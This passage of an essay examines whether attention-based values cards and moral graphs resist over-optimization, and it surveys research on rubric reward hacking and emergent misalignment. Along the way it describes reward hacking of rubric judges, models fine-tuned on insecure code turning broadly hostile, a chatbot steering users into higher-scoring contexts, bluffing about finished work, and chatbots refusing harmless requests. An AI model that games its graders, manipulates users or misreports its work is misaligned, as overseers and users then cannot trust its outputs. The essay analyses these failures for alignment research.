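| Badly worded criterion | "Details that do justice to the topic" becomes "as many details as possible". | The important detail gets lost among the others. |
| Wrong context | She follows the card when a stranger asks the way to the nearest hospital. | He has to listen to caveats when he needs directions. |
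| Wrong proportions | She attends almost entirely to the limits of her knowledge. | Her caveats are all true, but they make a safe medicine sound doubtful. |

Klingefjord and colleagues think current chatbots often make errors of context. They blame vague principles when models advocate diversity where it is out of place or refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. People who become parents or doctors develop values specific to those roles, such as a doctor's concern for informed consent, and a card that suits a doctor may not suit a friend. Tying each card to a context helps only if the AI can tell which context it is in.

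Errors of proportion are harder to spot, because each thing the agent attends to may well deserve some attention. Gardiner's *Attunement*, an essay on attention as an intellectual virtue, argues that disproportionate attention can mislead people even when every claim is true and well supported. Someone who constantly sees news stories about violent crimes by immigrants will probably overestimate how common such crimes are, and may start using them to explain unrelated social problems. Checking the facts in each story wouldn't correct either mistake.

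Gardiner also describes a mother, Ariana, who wonders whether her vegan daughter is getting enough iron. We can't tell from this one thought whether Ariana worries too much, because that depends on how often she thinks about it and whether she has any reason to. The same goes for an AI that warns people about a risk. A reviewer who read one reply might find the warning sensible, and would have to read many to discover that the AI gives it far too often.

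### One line missing from a card

Suppose developers delete the line about acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge, and an assistant follows the other three. A tenant tells it that his landlord has kept his $900 deposit and asks whether this is legal. The assistant looks for precise phrasings, so it distinguishes damage from ordinary wear. It looks for details that do justice to the topic, so it explains that landlords often have to list their deductions, and it gives the deadline as 30 days. It looks for openings, so it asks what reason the landlord gave and whether the tenant took photographs when he moved in.

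Most of this is useful, but the deadline depends on where the tenant lives, and the assistant's information may be out of date. The assistant would have looked for a chance to say so if it had the full card, but nothing prompts it to now that the line is gone. The tenant writes an angry letter citing a deadline that doesn't apply in his city.

The rest of the card gives the tenant some protection. The summary at the top still directs the assistant to notice how people could misread its words, which includes mistaking a guess for a settled fact. The question about the landlord's reasons might also lead the tenant to mention that he lives somewhere with unusual rules. Criteria on a card often overlap like this, so a speaker who misses something under one can still notice it under another, and in many conversations the deletion would make no difference.

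Now suppose a different system drafts thousands of replies and sends the one that scores highest on the three remaining lines. Admitting ignorance adds nothing to the score and takes up space that could hold another detail, so the highest-scoring reply leaves it out. An invented deadline with an invented statute number might outscore an accurate but vaguer answer. The deletion now affects nearly every conversation, including those in which the assistant would have done well. The missing line is like an attribute missing from the robot's objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the robot gives up that attribute to get more of whatever the objective includes.

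### How often the error matters

To illustrate how much the search contributes, suppose a missing criterion matters in 3% of situations and an agent faces 1,000 situations. If it does the first thing that occurs to it in each one, it errs in about 30.

Suppose instead that the agent considers n options each time. Each option has an independent 3% chance of exploiting the gap, and any option that exploits the gap scores higher by the agent's faulty standard than any option that doesn't. The agent then errs with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ, the chance that at least one option exploits the gap.

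| Options considered each time | Errors in 1,000 choices |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 87 |
| 10 | 263 |
| 100 | 952 |

The gap is the same size in every row. An optimizer that could also choose its situations wouldn't have to encounter the gap by chance, so it could err nearly every time.

The figure of 30 holds only if nobody else is looking for the gap either. If 100 of the 1,000 situations come from people who have found it and exploit it every time, the agent that takes situations as they come makes about 127 errors. Chatbots face such people every day. The 3% error rate is also an estimate from familiar situations, and it could be much higher in a job that nobody tested the agent on.

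### Boredom as a habit of noticing

The same comparison applies to the mind in *Value is Fragile* that lacks boredom and replays one experience forever. Boredom can be a way of attending, a habit of noticing that an activity has gone stale and looking for something else. It depends heavily on context. *seq rerun in praise of boredom*, a LessWrong summary of another Yudkowsky post, points out that we don't want to get bored with breathing but do want to get bored with playing one level of a video game over and over. We also don't want the game to count as a different one just because its pixels change shade.

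An otherwise ordinary person without this habit would finish a game level she enjoys and start it again without ever finding it stale. She would play it far more often than most people do, and miss other games that she would have loved. But she would still notice when a friend called, when she was hungry and when she had left a drawing unfinished, and each of these would take her away from the game. She would have no reason to work out the best possible experience, or to make sure that she never had to do anything else.

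The mind Yudkowsky imagines does have such a reason, because it compares experiences and keeps choosing the one that scores highest. Boredom would have interrupted the repetition, but the mind repeats that particular experience until the end of time because of the comparison.

Boredom, badly worded as a search for "pictures I haven't seen before," gives a similar contrast. A person searching this way might occasionally be pleased with a recolored video game level, but an agent that maximized the number of such pictures might fill the universe with random static.

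The case can still be harmful without a maximizer. Imagine an AI that chooses entertainment for a billion people by attending to what each of them enjoyed yesterday. It never notices sameness, so its choices gradually become monotonous. As long as people still get bored, they will complain, and the AI or its developers can respond. But if a few generations of this wore away people's taste for novelty, nobody would complain. The result would be close to the dull future Yudkowsky fears, even though the AI never tried to increase anything or search for a best experience.

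### Values without a perfect evaluator

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in several essays in 2022 that people demand error-free values from AI because they have a particular design in mind. In this design, one part of a system proposes plans, aiming only to get high scores from another part, the grader.

Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, points out that such a system aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so it has a reason to search for plans that the grader overrates. To be safe, the grader would have to be right about every plan the proposer could propose. Turner calls robust grading of this sort "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

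He explains the alternative with two imaginary schoolboys. One cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other cares about working hard. If the first boy were clever enough, his best plan would be to fool his mother, but fooling her would be no use to the second. When the second boy's friends start talking about a video game before school, he makes an excuse and leaves, because he expects the conversation to distract him in his maths class. He protects his attention without trying to work out which possible morning would contain the most work.

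Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions that operates in certain contexts. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when you see it or salivating at the word when you are hungry. Someone who lost the salivating habit would still like candy and wouldn't start pursuing a distorted substitute, whereas a maximizer might if someone deleted a term from the formula it maximizes. Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would try to avoid being fooled. If it wanted diamonds, it could predict that dwelling on a scenario built to deceive it would lead to fewer diamonds, so it would think about something else.

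Turner's "values" include much that Edelman would leave out, such as a craving for candy, which isn't part of living well, and an AI's desire for diamonds, which is still a desire for an outcome. But the argument seems to carry over to ways of attending. The honest friend has a gap in what she notices, and it may lead her to make a mistake, but no part of her is looking for that gap.

People who replied to Turner disputed whether an AI that holds its values directly is much safer, since those values have to come from somewhere. Suppose that during training, people reward an AI for showing them pictures of diamonds, which they mistake for real diamonds. The AI may come to value pictures, and it will then put all its planning ability into making them, without trying to deceive anyone. Turner's own example allows for this kind of error. If you replaced the concept of candy with that of flowers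 in those thousands of habits, you would get someone who eats flowers when hungry.

The replies also questioned how much an agent's care for its own values would help us. An AI with a fleet of diamond factories might find a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. It would then have to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. It may think very carefully about this, but it will be protecting its own concept of a diamond, which may not match ours. If it doesn't, the AI could see the change as a clever way to make more diamonds when its makers would consider it a loophole.

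Considering only three plans isn't automatically safe either. In the invented example, three plans led to 87 errors because the plans came up at random. If the process that suggests plans has already learned to favor high-scoring ones, three of its suggestions could be as dangerous as a hundred random plans.

A further objection is that when an agent notices that its values conflict and tries to make them consistent, a small difference in how it does so might change its values a great deal. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some of them could drop a bomb that would kill as many. Someone who noticed this could decide to care more about people far away, or less about people nearby.

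Turner's argument is convincing when criteria are missing, at least where the remaining ones overlap, but much less so when criteria are badly worded. An assistant that has learned to look for things that merely sound like relevant details will supply them in every conversation, without needing to search for anything.

Carlsmith's AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty has a mild form of this error. Suppose its honesty covers only literal truth and its helpfulness leans a little towards reassurance. It will sometimes comfort a worried patient with a statistic that is true but misleading. While it attends only to the patient in front of it, it has few options, so its odd concepts seldom change what it does. If someone asked it to plan a country's public health campaigns, it would have many more options, and its bias towards reassurance could affect every campaign.

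### What an inattentive agent never sees

In one respect, errors of attention may be worse than errors in a ranking. An agent that gives some harm half the weight it deserves will still change its decision if the harm is big enough, but an agent that doesn't notice the harm gives it no weight, however big it is. So not noticing something is more like leaving a part of value out of an objective than like giving it slightly the wrong weight.

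Gardiner says that attention determines which possibilities people take seriously and which features of their surroundings they monitor or neglect. This makes it hard for people to notice what they have missed. For example, someone may never realize that she hasn't learned any West African history.

Habits of attention can also strengthen themselves. Gardiner's example is Carrie, who tends to notice how expensive people's clothes are. She forms more and more beliefs about clothing, uses them to explain how people behave, and comes to think clothing is significant because she notices it so much. An AI that kept learning from its own conversations might do the same with whatever it already noticed too often.

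Gardiner thinks people can retrain their attention. A speaker who misses the signs that her listeners are bored can practice looking for them until she notices them without effort. A moral graph offers something similar for an AI, because participants can judge one card wiser than another for correcting an omission. But the speaker has to learn that she is boring people before she can practice, and participants can correct only the omissions they notice.

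How often an error matters is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Gardiner holds that we should usually judge attention by its overall pattern, but allows that a single lapse can be wrong in itself, as when someone continues a casual phone call after a stranger nearby falls off a pier. Similarly, an anaesthetist who watched everything except the patient's oxygen level might have a good record for months and then kill someone.

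For a powerful AI, the missing criterion might be whether people can undo its actions. Leaving it out might make no difference in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000, but in the other one the AI might permanently shut down something that a city depends on. Even an AI that never looked for such a case could do this harm if it met one while it had enough power.

People tend to overlook different things, so they can catch some of each other's mistakes. If two colleagues each overlook a certain kind of problem 3% of the time, and their lapses are unrelated, both will overlook it in about 9 cases out of 10,000. Two copies of the same model are likely to overlook it in the same cases, so checking one with the other adds little.

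Klingefjord and colleagues point out that a chatbot can talk with hundreds of millions of people, a moral situation no human has ever been in. If it makes a particular error in 3% of conversations, that error would occur three million times in a hundred million conversations. One advantage of this scale is that people would quickly notice a conspicuous error, and developers could correct every copy at once. A slight imbalance in what the chatbot draws attention to would be much harder to detect, and it could change what a whole society thinks about.

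### Whether trained errors stay local

A deleted line on a values card is an error in one criterion. Training an AI with that error might change other things too, and experiments on language models give some reason to expect this.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took chatbots that had already been through safety training and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on a fairly small set of examples. In these examples, an assistant responded to requests for code by writing code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. Afterwards, the chatbots wrote insecure code, and they also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and never did before the fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

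*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It also describes controls run by Betley and colleagues, in which neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational produced the effect. The educational code was insecure too, but the assistant seemed to have a different reason for writing it. It looks as though the models learned what kind of assistant would quietly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

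This fits McDowell's idea that the virtues are a single sensitivity, since a defect in one would then show up in the others. The experiments didn't test his view, and a chatbot may have nothing like a virtue. But the result still matters for anyone who hopes to train a separate disposition for each values card.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with very different examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists bad medical advice and examples of gaming a reward among the training data that produce it. It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who found that learning a broadly bad persona is easier for a model than learning to misbehave in just one area.

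Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrower solution, in which a model learns bad advice just as well but behaves better on other topics. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed during training, but none of the schedules they tried produced this result. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the bad examples more closely were also more misaligned on other topics.

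The damage was broad but uneven. Zhang and colleagues put together 1,414 questions of the kind people commonly ask chatbots, along with 320 about harmful topics and 24 from the original research. They generated 50 or 100 answers to each question and had other language models score them. Harmlessness scores for individual questions ranged from 73 to 99. The models' internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. A developer who tested only a few questions could easily pick ones on which the model still behaved well.

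One of their findings complicates the explanation based on character. They trained models on chemistry answers that people wrote on a question-and-answer website, with the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Popular chemistry answers presumably don't teach a model to be malicious, so some of the damage may come from forgetting, where any narrow training partly overwrites earlier safety training.

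*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests how closely a model's honesty is connected to its other good behavior. Fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test called MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction they had linked to honesty. With one method, the honesty score rose to 79.4%, well above its original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2%, so making the model more honest only partly restored its other good behavior.

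All this evidence comes from unusual training. The worst datasets consist of harmful answers on a single topic, which is very different from a values card with one line missing. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that such narrow data is an unrealistic proxy for full training and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples. But harmless training data can also have odd effects. In later work, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

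These results don't show what would happen if developers trained a model on the shortened "Honest Exchange" card. The model might only admit its limits less often, or it might learn that it is the kind of assistant that bluffs and start to bluff about whether it has finished a task or tested its own code. In the second case, the damage in a single conversation would still be small, but the error would spread to behavior that the missing line didn't cover.

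Anthropic relies on a similar idea in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. The company says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because training a narrow behavior can change a model's broader understanding of itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. By the same reasoning, a good lesson could also spread, so a model that understood why honesty matters might be honest in situations nobody had foreseen.

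The constitution still includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic accepts that firm rules make more sense where an error would be very severe, and where people might otherwise manipulate the model's judgment. It also warns that copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and their consistent mistakes add up. These are Anthropic's reasons for its approach to training, not evidence that the approach works. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give models subtly wrong values amid otherwise ordinary training and check how they behave on everything else.

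## Attentional values as a training target

Klingefjord and colleagues propose that developers train chatbots on the results of Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure that collects values from a large group of people and works out which of those values should guide a chatbot in which situation. They left the training for future work, so their claims about over-optimization are predictions. Other researchers have since run experiments on a similar training target, and these give some idea of whether the predictions are right.

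### From interviews to a ranking

The procedure starts with a question that is hard for a chatbot to answer well. Participants in the 2024 trial chose one of three: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

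People usually reply with a rule, a goal or a slogan. The interviewer can then ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask about a time when the person lived by it and what they paid attention to. If they can't think of an example, it asks about someone they admire. Once it has a list of what the person attends to, it checks that the items aren't merely means to a result and writes a values card, which the person can edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card. A prompted model also merged duplicate cards, and 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

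GPT-4 then looks for pairs of cards in which one might improve on the other, and writes a story about someone who moves from one to the other. In one story, a person who wanted to instill discipline realizes that the purpose of discipline was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can produce it better. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agree, the moral graph gets an arrow from the old card to the new one, labeled with the context, such as "When advising someone in distress".

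A value is "wiser" than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment wouldn't count, because the person would be caring about something else and wouldn't necessarily understand curiosity any better.

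The last step is to rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages. A card gains credit from each arrow that points to it, and more if the arrow comes from a high-ranking card. Suppose people judge card A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D have one vote each, so counting votes gives a tie. With PageRank's usual settings, B scores 0.18, A scores 0.34 and D scores 0.47, because the vote for A also raises D's score. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals. The method assumes that if D improves on A and A improves on B, then D improves on B. They found that this seems to hold for at least one such step, and think it needs more research.

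### The trial

The 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, and half of them finished within 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The arrows cover at most 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, but many pairs come from different questions and nobody would need to compare them. The arrows formed only one small cycle.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. The process also scored better on the relevant survey questions than one in which people vote on each other's short written statements.

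The 89% comes from a fairly narrow question, which asked participants whether their own card had ended up in a fair position after they saw it beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. An appendix reports what seems to be the same figure, but describes it as the share of people who endorsed the winning card over their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think their card lost fairly without endorsing the winner.

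There is also some encouraging evidence, though only from one card on one question, that the ranking picks out relevant experience. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, this card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count.

All these figures measure legitimacy, meaning whether people accept the process and its result. They don't measure what happens when a system optimizes for the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues list robustness among their criteria, but they mean that a third party would find it hard to influence the graph, for example through a political campaign. They also acknowledge that they collected opinions only about the graph, and that full legitimacy would depend on what people think of the models trained on it.

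The arrows may partly reflect GPT-4's opinions too. It wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction.

### Turning the graph into a score

A moral graph is still meant to become an objective for training, and Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways of turning it into one. In the simpler one, a model identifies the context of a conversation, retrieves the highest-ranking card for that context, and has people or another model rate how well each reply adheres to it. If x is the conversation so far and y is the reply, the reward is

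R(x, y) = s(y, v(c(x)))

where c picks out the context, v finds the card and s is the rating. (The notation is new here.) The other way is to generate a reply for every card that applies, order the replies by their cards' positions in the graph, and train a reward model on the ordering. This is ordinary training on preferences, except that the preferences come from the graph.

Either way, a person's habit of attention is turned into a score for a piece of text. Suppose the "Honest Exchange" card applies, which mentions openings for the other person to share what they know. A model could learn to find a point where the user probably has information it lacks, and ask about that. Or it could learn to end every reply with "What do you think?" If the rater gives both the same score, training won't favor the first.

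Klingefjord and colleagues have two reasons for expecting less over-optimization. One is that each value applies only in its own context, and the context changes many times over a conversation, so training is less likely to push any one value too hard or apply it everywhere. This seems right, because a system with hundreds of local targets has less reason to remake the world around one of them. But restricting a value to a context doesn't limit how hard training pushes it there, and they concede that over-optimization could still occur within a context.

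The contexts may also limit the cards less than they seem to. When participants in the trial saw a mixture of cards, they were about as likely to choose one from a different question (38.3% of the time) as one from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize, which is one of their aims. However, the more widely a card applies, the less its context protects against applying it everywhere.

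A chatbot's replies also affect which contexts it faces next, so rewarding its total score over a conversation can teach it to steer users toward contexts where it scores well. Suppose its replies average 0.9 with distressed users and 0.6 with angry ones. It would then gain an average of 0.3 per later turn by making an angry user distressed. Developers could remove this incentive by rewarding each reply only for its own score in the given context, ignoring its effect on later scores.

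The other reason is that attentional policies are closer than goals or preferences to what people care about. Even if they are, training still optimizes the rating, and a rater sees only the words of the reply. A rater with a perfect description of what an honest person attends to can still overrate a reply that merely looks honest. A better card may reduce the typical error in the score, but the loss under strong optimization depends on the errors in the highest-scoring replies.

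The same problem arises in their plan for superintelligence. They hope that a superintelligent AI could add its own values and arrows to the graph, and that people would check whether each change is a gain in wisdom. If the AI drafted a million stories and submitted the ones people found most convincing, it would be optimizing for people's approval. Klingefjord and colleagues also warn that the graph may do poorly in situations very different from any people have faced, and a superintelligent AI would probably face many of those.

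### Over-optimization of rubrics

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provided the standard measurements of over-optimization in chatbot training. They optimized a chatbot against an imperfect reward model and scored it with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for the true objective. Beyond a certain point, more optimization lowered the gold score. *Chasing the Tail* notes that they found this both with reinforcement learning and when picking the best of several replies.

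The closest thing to training on values cards is a newer method that uses rubrics. A rubric is a short list of criteria for answering one particular prompt, such as naming the symptoms that mean a patient should go to the hospital. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

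Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the reply as meeting it and 0 otherwise. Like a values card, a rubric can be read by people and applies only in its own context. That context is even narrower than a values card's, because each prompt has its own rubric. If tying criteria to a context were enough to prevent over-optimization, rubrics shouldn't suffer from it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models that played no part in the training checked the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge were rejected by all three checkers.

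| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 15% and 21% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

The weak judge seemed fairly accurate before training, when it agreed with the checkers on about 83% of the model's medical replies. Training then steered the model toward replies that the judge got wrong, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary replies was a poor guide to its accuracy during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

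Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of these mistakes into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when the reply met only part of a criterion, only implied the right point, or made a related point instead. The proportions barely changed during training or between judges, which suggests that the problem lies in checking criteria of this kind and not in one particular model. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a judge gives a high score for information that is absent from the reply. In that experiment, the training reward rose while stronger judges found that the replies met fewer of the criteria.

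Judging replies against values cards might be harder still. A judge can check whether a medical reply mentions a symptom, but to apply a line about "details that do justice to the topic", it has to decide which details matter. When a reply admits no limits to the model's knowledge, the judge also has to work out whether there were any to admit.

Better judges wouldn't solve everything. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who judged the replies as a whole preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly in completeness and on criteria that reward a reply for including something, but it had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. They present this link as a correlation, but it makes sense, because adding a claim can satisfy one criterion and rarely violates another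 unless the rubric penalizes errors or padding.

Values cards look vulnerable to this. Every line of the "Honest Exchange" card names something to look for: precise phrasings, details, opportunities, openings. That is a sensible way to describe attention, since a person who looks for an opening and doesn't find one just carries on. But if the card is used to score replies, a reply scores higher for containing all four, whether or not the conversation needs them.

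How a developer combines the criteria also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that when a reward is a weighted sum, a model learns to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Its medical answers covered more points but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physicians' criteria that the training hadn't used. In medicine and dialogue, changing how the criteria were combined, without rewording them, affected this failure. The paper's remedy groups the criteria into dimensions that a reply has to satisfy together.

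This would suit values cards fairly well, because the policies on a card are meant to work together. If the assistant that gave a tenant an invented legal deadline met three of the four lines on the card, it would score 75% under a simple average but zero if all four lines had to hold. But a reply with no uncertainty to admit might also score zero, unless the judge could tell that the line about uncertainty didn't apply.

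Other remedies try to make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the list the model optimizes for keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training. A developer could apply either method to values cards.

The size of the damage matters to the fragility argument. In *Rubric Dropout*'s ordinary comparison run, a model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% on a separate, difficult medical test around step 240. Over steps 400 to 600 it averaged 28.2%, about a tenth lower, while its score on the proxy climbed to 72%. In science, the score fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4%, a loss of about a quarter. Those are serious failures for a product, but the answers were far from worthless. The experiments also used small models and short training runs, while the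 fragility claim is about much stronger optimizers. They are therefore good evidence that training on cards would lead to over-optimization if developers pushed it far enough, but weak evidence about how bad it could get.

### Models trained on attentional policies

A developer can use values cards to influence a model's replies without optimizing those replies to score well on the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues did this by prompting GPT-4 to retrieve suitable cards during a conversation, reason about which lines applied, and then reply.

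They also said in 2024 that they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. There doesn't seem to be a published test of such a model. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to use synthetic data for the next step and warned that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved much on existing methods.

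The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. To train it, the institute gathered questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory. For each question, a stronger model reasoned about the user's situation and what it would be wise to attend to. The institute checked that these considerations were constitutive, generated a reply based on them, and fine-tuned the small model on the results. Its attentional policies came from another model's reasoning rather than from a graph that people had voted on.

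WiseLLama-8B also marks passages in its replies with the situation and the policy behind them, so users can see a values card next to the text. These labels make the model's stated values easy to inspect, but they don't guarantee that the policy influenced the passage, since a model could learn to write the passage and then attach a suitable label. The Meaning Alignment Institute's own list of open questions includes how to tell whether values guided an action.

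The institute recruited 78 crowd workers to rate replies to questions the model hadn't seen in training. They found the model's replies more interesting and novel. The institute describes the model as less prone to lecturing, but says the findings are "by no means conclusive evidence" of integrity. The test also didn't increase the optimization pressure to find the point at which quality starts to fall, which someone worried about over-optimization would want to know.

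Developers could fairly easily run such a test with Mahmoud and colleagues' methods. They could train a model to score well on values cards according to one judge, have other judges check the scores, and ask people who have never seen the cards which replies they prefer. The model would be over-optimized if its score kept rising while people began to prefer replies from earlier versions.

Mahmoud and colleagues have another measure that seems well suited to attentional values. They put the rubric in front of the model, let it write replies, and then calculated how likely the same model would be to write those replies without the rubric:

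Δ = average of [log P(reply | question) − log P(reply | question and rubric)]

The average is per token, which is roughly a piece of a word. If Δ is close to zero, the model writes in much the same way whether or not it is given the criteria, like a person who is tactful without being reminded. In all four main training runs, the correlation between Δ and the score from the three checkers was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving partway through training, even though the reward kept going up. Developers could use Δ to decide when to stop training on a values card. Δ measures only wording, so it can't show that a model attends to anything, but it doesn't depend on the judge that the model is learning to satisfy.

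### Paying for measured flourishing

Payments tied to a score can create pressure to raise it, just as training can. The Meaning Alignment Institute proposed AI "market intermediaries" in June 2025, and Edelman and colleagues took up the idea of having them pay suppliers for customers' measured flourishing. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members had lasting vitality, rather than by collecting fees from people who never come.

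Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender system, then a count of daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for the market. Subscriptions and clicks are poor measures of benefit, and individual consumers have little power to demand better ones. The proposed intermediary could assess outcomes that used to be too expensive to measure, and it would represent enough customers to bargain with large companies.

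But suppliers would still have a reason to raise the measurement without raising flourishing, and how strong it is depends partly on auditing. Suppose that, for the same cost, a gym can either raise its members' real vitality by 5 points or raise their measured vitality by 8 points without helping them, perhaps by scheduling the assessment right after an enjoyable class. If audits catch the trick with probability p and cancel the extra points, the trick pays better whenever

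8 × (1 − p) > 5

which means whenever audits catch it less than 37.5% of the time. If the gym also has to pay a penalty equal to the points it claimed, the threshold falls to about 19%. (The numbers are invented.) So the scheme could work if cheating is easy enough to detect or the penalties are high enough. The danger is greater when suppliers are themselves capable AI systems that can search for tricks the auditors have never seen.

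Edelman and colleagues want a description of flourishing that resists manipulation, which they leave as an open question, and that is easy to model mathematically. Ease of modeling may be hard to combine with their view that values need a rich structure. In their example, a user says she wants to live healthily, and her assistant finds out that she cares about vitality and joy in physical activity, not about maximizing biomarkers. An intermediary that pays for joy has to measure it, and the measurement will probably be cruder than what she meant.

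Another risk is that the measurement changes what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over. A person who starts wearing a step counter to get healthier may end up caring mainly about her step count. Edelman and colleagues cite Nguyen when they warn that AI assistants could cause "value collapse" by leading users toward thin objectives that are easy to optimize.

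Attentional values may be especially vulnerable to value capture. Suppose a gym member values noticing how her body feels when she moves, and her intermediary starts recording how often she notices. If she begins to check whether she has noticed enough this week, part of her attention has moved from her body to a result. By Edelman's tests, the policy is becoming instrumental. The gym might encourage this, since a member who watches her score will help raise it.

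Value capture is also harder to detect than ordinary over-optimization. When a supplier games a measurement, the customer's values stay the same, so she can complain that the score doesn't reflect her life. But if the measurement has changed her values, she may agree with the score, and an intermediary that pays for flourishing by the customers' own standards would record a success.

Edelman and colleagues' models of value are meant to show whether the change was a gain in wisdom or a drift that she wouldn't endorse on reflection. One way to check is to build a moral graph by asking people whether someone who moved from the old value to the new one became wiser. In the 2024 trial, though, people judged this after reading a story designed to make the change look plausible, and a supplier with a financial interest in the answer could write such a story too. One precaution would be to keep the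 cards that customers wrote before the contract began and have people with no connection to the supplier compare them with the later ones without reading a story.

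## Whether good futures still need an outcome target

Audits and old values cards could help protect one customer's way of living, but Yudkowsky's main claim is about the whole future. It might be true even if every person and every AI chose by attending. In *Value is Fragile* he says he would welcome a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he doesn't think it would come about by itself. If people stop steering by human values, he expects the future to be dull and pointless, with nobody left who wants to make it better.

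The honest friend corrects false impressions as they come up, without trying to bring about any particular future. A world full of people like her might still gradually become terrible.

### What attending depends on

A person can be honest with a friend only if she has a friend, time to talk, and enough security that she won't lose her home over a frank remark. People a thousand years from now, if they exist, will need the same things. Wanting people and these conditions to exist is a concern about outcomes, like wanting no one to starve. Both concerns fail Edelman's tests for a way of attending for the same reasons.

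Edelman comes close to this concern when he discusses Janet, who took the soul-crushing job to feed her children. He says that, if anything, she prefers a better situation where she could choose by her values. He suggests asking people like her whether they wish their choice had come up in different circumstances, and using the answers in welfare calculations, though he isn't sure how. Janet's wish is only about her own life. But a government that tried to give everyone like her a better situation would need some idea of what society should be like, and Edelman doesn't count that kind of social vision as a value. So the attentional account seems to depend on at least one outcome that it excludes from values.

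People may want to turn that outcome into a target. Edelman wants economists and recommender systems to count only meaningful choices, those that express the chooser's values, when they work out what benefits people. Suppose someone gave a powerful AI the job of maximizing the number of such choices, which Edelman doesn't propose.

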